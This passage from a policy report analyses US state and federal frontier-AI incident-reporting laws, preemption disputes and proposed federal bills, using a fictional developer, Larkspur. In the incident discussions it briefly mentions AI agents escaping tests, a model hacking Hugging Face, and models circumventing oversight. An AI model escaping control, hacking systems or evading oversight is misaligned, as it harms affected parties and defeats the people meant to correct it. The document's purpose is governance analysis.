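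Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the computing threshold instead. If the model used less than 10^26 operations, SB 53 would only have encouraged a report, however serious the incident. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more models but would not make a break-in without injuries reportable.

New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and no breakout so far has clearly met it, according to Fischer and Presta. Their 72-hour deadline will therefore not apply to most incidents like those of 2026. Anthropic's 20 visa applications would probably not have qualified either. The federal guidance of October 2026 covers far more incidents, but reporting under it is voluntary.

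OpenAI did notify the European Union's AI Office about the Hugging Face hack. It is unclear whether EU law required this, since its definition of a serious incident may not cover the hack either. Fischer and Presta report that the office still judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

Even when an incident falls short of the definition, California can penalize a large developer for failing to comply with its own safety framework. The penalty is the same, up to $1 million. If an escape showed that Larkspur had skipped a control it promised in its framework, the Attorney General could sue. Developers can't avoid this entirely by promising less, because the law requires their frameworks to cover certain subjects, including models that circumvent oversight.

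Matias and Zhang would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and where people deploy it, because a computing threshold can't account for any of these. They also want companies throughout the supply chain to report, not just the original developer. That would catch more incidents, but many more companies would have to work out whether the law applied to them. With a computing threshold, most developers would at least know whether it applied before they started training.

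By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a California agency must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The review doesn't have to consider the definition of "critical safety incident", so legislators may have to address the Hugging Face problem themselves.

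### When a federal standard can replace a state report

All three laws let a developer satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal document's requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's, and the document must be intended to address catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require a report to the state.

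The states differ on the details:

- California's emergency office may designate a federal standard by regulation, but doesn't have to.
- New York's office has the same choice. A developer that relies on the federal standard must still send New York a copy of each report at the same time as it reports to federal authorities.
- Illinois must designate any standard that qualifies, but the standard must also require independent audits equivalent to its own. In return, a developer can use it to meet other parts of the Illinois law as well as incident reporting.

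Because guidance documents count, a voluntary federal text could qualify. The October guidance is the obvious candidate in California and New York, but each state would have to find the guidance's reporting instructions at least as strict as its own, including on timing. The guidance would need an audit requirement to qualify in Illinois. The Super Intelligence Force's October statement is probably too vague to qualify. A revived version of BIS's quarterly rule might not qualify either, since the original did not require prompt notice of incidents.

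A developer must declare that it will use the federal route, and after that, failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. Suppose California designated the October guidance, which is voluntary under federal law, and Larkspur opted in. If Larkspur then ignored the guidance on reporting, no federal agency could punish it for that, but California's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million under state law.

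### What the December 2025 order has produced

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and argues that state-by-state regulation creates a patchwork that is especially hard on start-ups. Until a national standard exists, it directs federal officials to challenge the state laws they consider most onerous.

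| Instruction | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce to publish a list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear whether it has appeared |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce's list | Promised by its chairman in December 2025; unclear whether it has begun |
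| White House advisers to recommend legislation | None | A legislative framework in March 2026 |

JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* gives the start date of the litigation task force. The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws, so it has no connection with the Super Intelligence Force.

The Justice Department's main known action against a state AI law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not incident reporting. In April 2026, xAI sued to block a Colorado law against such discrimination, and the department joined the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee (Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appeared to be the first federal attempt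 to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the company's request for an injunction (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The department did not respond when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). It does not seem to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

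The FCC instruction matters more for reporting because a national standard would preempt (displace) conflicting state laws. But the FCC's deadline to open a proceeding is counted from the day Commerce publishes its list, so there is no deadline until Commerce publishes. If Commerce had published on time, the deadline would have been June 9, 2026. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, could open a proceeding without waiting for the list, and *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reports that he said the day after the order that the FCC would open one.

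The order also puts financial pressure on states. It directs Commerce to deny some federal broadband money to states with laws on the department's list, and directs other agencies to assess whether they can attach similar conditions to grants. A state can still keep its law if it gives up the money.

### Why the order can't override a state law

The Constitution makes federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. An executive order is neither, so it can displace a state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress gave the president. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that an order on labor relations in the federal workforce could override state libel law, but in that case the president was managing the government's own employees. President Bush later told state courts to reconsider certain criminal cases to comply with an international ruling. The Court held in *Medellín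 v. Texas* (2008) that Texas did not have to obey, because no treaty or statute gave him that power.

An order telling California to stop collecting incident reports would be much more like Bush's. Trump's order doesn't do this, and it states that the administration "must act with the Congress" to get a national standard. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, a lawsuit would change what developers must do only if Commerce refers a state law, the Justice Department sues and a court blocks the law. But the department could also sue without a referral from Commerce, because the order makes referral only one source of cases.

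The order suggests several grounds for these lawsuits, but none applies easily to incident reporting. The department could argue that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but there is no federal reporting rule for them to conflict with, and a developer can follow both voluntary guidance and state law. It could also argue that the states are regulating interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

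The First Amendment may be the best argument against state reporting laws. The order tells Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel developers to "disclose or report information". The requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk is the part of the state laws most vulnerable to this challenge, because the Ninth Circuit has objected to making companies give opinions about potential harm. A requirement to report confidentially that an agent injured someone on a certain date is much easier to defend.

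The FCC would need authority from Congress too. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an agency can't preempt state law unless Congress has given it the power to act. According to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), the Congressional Research Service applied the same principle to AI, saying the FCC can preempt state rules on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* argues that nothing in the Communications Act appears relevant to AI and that the FCC had never claimed authority over AI.

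A bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general made a similar objection in December 2025, in response to an FCC inquiry that began before Trump's order. According to Cozen O'Connor's *Bipartisan AGs Urge FCC to Refrain from Preempting State AI Laws*, they said the agency lacked statutory authority and should leave preemption to Congress. Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption* quotes them as arguing that the state laws they cited were not "remotely related" to the entry or operation of telecommunications networks. The FCC could perhaps regulate an AI system that makes phone calls, but it would struggle to claim authority over a model that escapes from a test in a data center.

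Congress could preempt the state laws, but attempts to pass a law doing so had failed by the spring of 2026. By its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

### One recipient or several?

A single national recipient of incident reports could more easily notice patterns. If two developers' agents exploited the same software flaw, and one developer reported to California and the other to New York, both states might miss the connection. The NSA might also know that a foreign intelligence service was using that flaw. All three states can forward incident reports to the federal government, but none is required to.

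Developers would benefit too, because a company in the middle of an emergency would have one form and one deadline, and fewer offices would hold sensitive descriptions of how its controls failed. State rules are also likely to multiply. WilmerHale expects a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal AI legislation after the November elections, and New York's office can add reporting requirements without a new law. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* warns that even with a federal law, developers could still face additional requirements that differ by state.

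For incident reports, though, state requirements still vary little. Three states define an incident in nearly the same way, and a developer could send all three the same short account within 72 hours. The requirements for audits and disclosure statements differ more, so a national standard would save more work there.

The best argument for state enforcement is that there is no federal enforcement to replace it. If Congress blocked the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, Larkspur would no longer have to report even an incident that killed someone, unless another law covered it. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker made a similar argument when he signed SB 315, saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

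State laws last longer than executive orders because a new president can't repeal them. And a state attorney general doesn't work for the president, which matters when the federal government is buying from a developer or fighting it in court. But an ambitious attorney general could use a minor violation, such as a late report, to get attention, and a state office may lack the expertise to judge a technical explanation.

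Congress could let one federal office receive the reports and still allow states to sue. It has done something similar with children's online privacy, where the FTC writes the rules and state attorneys general can enforce them. New York's requirement for simultaneous copies would be worth keeping in such a law, because a state can't easily act on a late or misleading report it never sees.

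## Which agency would proposed federal laws put in charge?

The leading House bills of 2026 would put the Commerce Department in charge of frontier AI. A 2025 Senate bill would give that role to the Energy Department, and a smaller House bill would let Homeland Security shut down dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

### Energy: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a program for testing AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the Energy Secretary needed for the tests, including a model's code, training data and weights.

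A developer would have to meet both duties before releasing a covered model. But the bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly in testing. It is also unclear whether the developer would have to wait for the results, because Energy has no deadline for finishing a test.

The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. If Larkspur, the fictional developer from earlier examples, refused to cooperate for 90 days, it would owe at least $90 million, or four and a half days of its revenue. The bill doesn't name anyone to collect the fine, so the Justice Department would presumably have to sue for it.

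The bill defines an "adverse AI incident" in detail, including loss of control and deception, but it would not require developers to report one. Energy would use the definition only to estimate how likely such incidents are. The bill also gives no role to any other department, even though the intelligence agencies know more than Energy does about one of the dangers it lists, that a foreign adversary could turn a model into a weapon.

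The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the law's passage, Energy would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include a new agency. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extreme danger, praises the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* for taking the possibility seriously.

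### The 2024 framework that left the choice open

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework for AI models that could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They wanted developers to notify an oversight body before training such a model and get a license before releasing it.

The senators suggested that this body could be Commerce, Energy, a committee of agencies similar to the one that reviews foreign investment, or a new agency. By December 2024 they had settled on Commerce and introduced a bill to create an AI safety review office there. The bill expired a few weeks later when that Congress ended, and Romney retired.

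### Commerce: the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have led the House effort. The June 2026 draft of their *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have written Commerce's testing center into law and had it certify outside auditors, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Later that month, the House Science Committee approved a separate Obernolte bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

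In July, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the narrower *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive the reports and license the outside verifiers. The table compares the July text with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and with the SAFE AI Act, which three other House members have outlined (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

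| | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SAFE AI Act, November 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Energy Secretary designs the tests | Under Secretary of Commerce | Agency not named |
| Who receives reports | Energy, on request | Under Secretary; state attorneys general who opt in | Agency not named |
| Other departments that must be consulted | None | None | None mentioned |
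| Who seeks penalties | Not named | Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | Not named |
| Penalty for not reporting | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Civil penalties, amount not given |
| Which court reviews | Not named | D.C. federal district court for emergency orders; no special court for the rest | Not named |
| Effect on state laws | None mentioned | Blocks new state duties on frontier reporting and audits | States can go further |

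The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Unlike the state laws, it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, which didn't meet California's definition, would probably have been reportable if the model was above the computing threshold. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the Under Secretary would need to explain whether the term covers cases such as an agent submitting a form on the wrong website.

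The bill's threshold is a problem. It starts at 10^26 operations, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach, and the Under Secretary could raise it but not lower it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Commerce would have to ask Congress for a new law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a little more flexible because Energy could propose a broader or narrower definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

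Surprisingly, the FRONTIER Act would not require Commerce to consult other agencies, though even the 2023 order required it to consult four other officials. Commerce could judge whether a model helps people build nuclear weapons without asking the Department of Energy, which builds them. In practice it would probably ask, but Energy could not insist. Congress could fix this by requiring a written assessment from Energy or the intelligence agencies while leaving the decision to Commerce.

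### Who could shut a model down?

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could overrule them. If Commerce suspended Larkspur's main model, the case could go like this:

1. Day 0. Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately. It normally has to give Larkspur a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this if the danger is too close.
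2. Day 10. This is Larkspur's last day to request a hearing inside Commerce.
3. Day 40. If Larkspur asked on Day 10, Commerce has to decide by now. It bears the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. Day 45. The provisional order expires. To keep the model off, Commerce must issue a final order with written findings, which Larkspur can challenge in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
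5. Day 135. A final order issued on Day 45 expires, unless Commerce makes a new finding and renews it for up to 90 days.

For up to 45 days, then, no court could review the order except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the model brought in half of Larkspur's revenue, the company would lose $450 million in that time. The maximum fine for defying the order is $10 million per violation per day, the same as the daily revenue Larkspur would lose by obeying it. A willful violation also carries a criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison, which is the stronger deterrent.

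The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and an imminent one as "present or impending." Read literally, a present risk meets the trigger even if the disaster itself is not close. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, but it would not hear the case until Commerce had issued a final order.

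The bill would reduce the government's power in one respect, by making this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, Commerce could not have used export law for that purpose, as it may have done against Anthropic in June 2026. But officials could give another reason, such as protecting technology from foreign rivals, and a developer would then have to prove that the catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

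Representative Ted Lieu's bill, also from July, would similarly let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill to the Hugging Face incident.

The SAFE AI Act would also include emergency authority for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the announced summary does not define what evidence would establish such a danger. Targeted News Service reports that the sponsors released a full draft on December 2. A definition in that draft could answer the objection.

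### Where the bills stand after the midterms

As of September 17, the House had passed none of the 11 AI bills that its committees approved over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, had been pushing for a committee vote that month and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The bill was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*).

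Senators were interested too. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On September 16, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many others asked Senate leaders for mandatory safety standards set by the government rather than by companies, but they did not ask for a particular agency.

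The House sponsors revised their proposal in November. According to the Bureau of AI, the updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, broaden incident reporting and add penalties related to near-misses. It would also include a "federal floor" for state laws. If that lets states add stricter rules, it would reverse one of the most disputed parts of the earlier drafts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, had called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would block so many state laws.

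Bills that Congress has not passed will expire when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new agenda. Even with their new majorities, Democrats would normally need the votes of at least five Senate Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. Bills with sponsors from both parties have a better chance, which may favor the existing drafts over more ambitious ones.

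### The case for each home

Commerce could start soonest because its testing center already works with developers and BIS knows how to collect confidential information from companies. The think tank FAI supports the FRONTIER Act partly because Commerce would not have to do all the technical work. Commerce would license private specialists to assess the largest developers, and would step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by one of the idea's originators, argues that the government now relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose.

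The main objection to putting Commerce in charge is that its job also includes helping American companies grow and sell abroad. Congress faced this problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and abolished it in 1974 to separate promotion from regulation. The FRONTIER Act tries to separate the two jobs inside Commerce by creating the new Under Secretary. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official without a Senate vote and would make the emergency decisions personally. An Under Secretary who upset an important company would have little protection.

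Private verifiers also have a conflict of interest, because each developer would hire its own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they were selling, and the agencies gave excellent ratings to bad ones. Under the bill, Commerce could revoke a verifier's license for lacking independence or for approving models that turn out to be unacceptably dangerous. That would help, but the bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits, so injured people could rarely hold them to account.

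Energy's advantage is that its cleared scientists could examine dangerous capabilities that most Commerce staff could not discuss. Critics point out that it has little experience regulating software companies. Supporters can reply that testing matters more than rule-writing at this stage, and that the department already regulates other private industry, for example by setting efficiency standards for appliances. Energy also shares Commerce's conflict, because in November 2025 Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, and it has worked with leading developers on that program. Holding every developer's model weights would also be a bigger security risk than holding the reports BIS planned to collect in 2024, even for a department used to guarding secrets.

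None of the leading bills puts Defense or an intelligence agency in charge. The NSA has the skill, but the public would find it hard to trust an intelligence agency as a regulator because of the agencies' past spying on Americans. Defense would be regulating its own suppliers. A more promising approach is to use their expertise without giving them control. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have NIST, Energy's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI within six months. It would also have independent examiners work inside the companies. The weak point is that the agencies would set hazard levels jointly, so someone would need the power to settle any disagreement.

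Homeland Security already coordinates emergencies and defends civilian networks, so it is a natural choice to order the shutdown of a model that is attacking those networks. Making it a general regulator would be harder. WilmerHale expects Congress to investigate how staff and budget cuts have weakened CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency.

A new agency could avoid most of these conflicts, since Congress could give it specialist staff and a single job. But setting it up would take time, and AI changes a lot in a year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, even though it inherited staff and powers from existing regulators. Congress could reduce the delay by having Commerce collect reports at first and setting a date for a new agency to take over, though Commerce might resist giving up that power, as departments usually do.

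### Could a commission be independent of the president?

Congress has traditionally made regulators independent by putting several commissioners in charge and letting the president fire them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

*Trump v. Slaughter* is about the same agency. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, because her service was inconsistent with his priorities. He did not accuse her of neglect or misconduct. That September, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the firing take effect while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

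After *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire members of an AI commission over a disagreement, because a commission that wrote reporting rules, investigated developers and sued them would closely resemble the FTC. The Court suggested in May 2025 that the Federal Reserve is different, calling it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks, but an AI regulator would have no such history. A single director would have an even weaker claim to protection, because the Court ruled in 2020 that the president must be free to fire the sole head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

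Congress could also protect the commission in ways that don't depend on who can be fired. It could give the commission specific duties with deadlines, so that a court could order it to act. It could require developers to send incident reports to the commission and congressional committees at the same time, which would make it harder for the White House to suppress a report. Fees from developers could pay for the staff, but Congress would have to design the fees so that the commission didn't come to depend on the companies.

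State enforcement may be the best protection, but the FRONTIER Act would require a state to stop its case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation. This is a serious weakness because an administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own case and settle cheaply, which would probably end the state's case too. Congress could prevent this by letting both cases continue, or by requiring a judge to approve any settlement after hearing from the state.

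Independence also makes an agency less accountable to voters, who can hold a president responsible for a bad decision by the Commerce Secretary but can do little about a commissioner with a seven-year term. This objection is strongest for the power to shut down a model in an emergency and weaker for receiving incident reports, where the main danger is that officials will treat friendly companies differently from those they dislike.

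### An industry body under federal supervision

Another proposal would have developers regulate themselves through an organization that a federal agency supervises. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees stockbrokers. Most brokerage firms have to join. FINRA writes rules for them, examines their records and can fine them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

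The electricity industry is a closer comparison. Power companies followed voluntary reliability standards until a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. In 2005 Congress made such standards mandatory, and an industry-funded organization now writes and enforces them under a federal regulator. AI regulation could likewise move from the voluntary accord of September 2026 to binding rules.

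An AI version could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise work for the developers, and it could update technical standards faster than a government agency. It could also use incident reports to warn every lab about a faulty safeguard within hours.

But there are thousands of brokerage firms and only a handful of frontier developers. Two or three developers could dominate the organization and write rules that suited them or kept out smaller competitors. Larkspur might also hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to a body its rivals help run. Independent directors and a separate staff for incident reports would reduce both problems. If every report also went to the supervising agency, the members could not keep a failure among themselves.

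The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give a private body. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA, a private regulator, probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator would therefore need a government agency to approve its rules and review its most serious penalties. Congress would still have to choose that agency, and the president could probably still fire its leaders.
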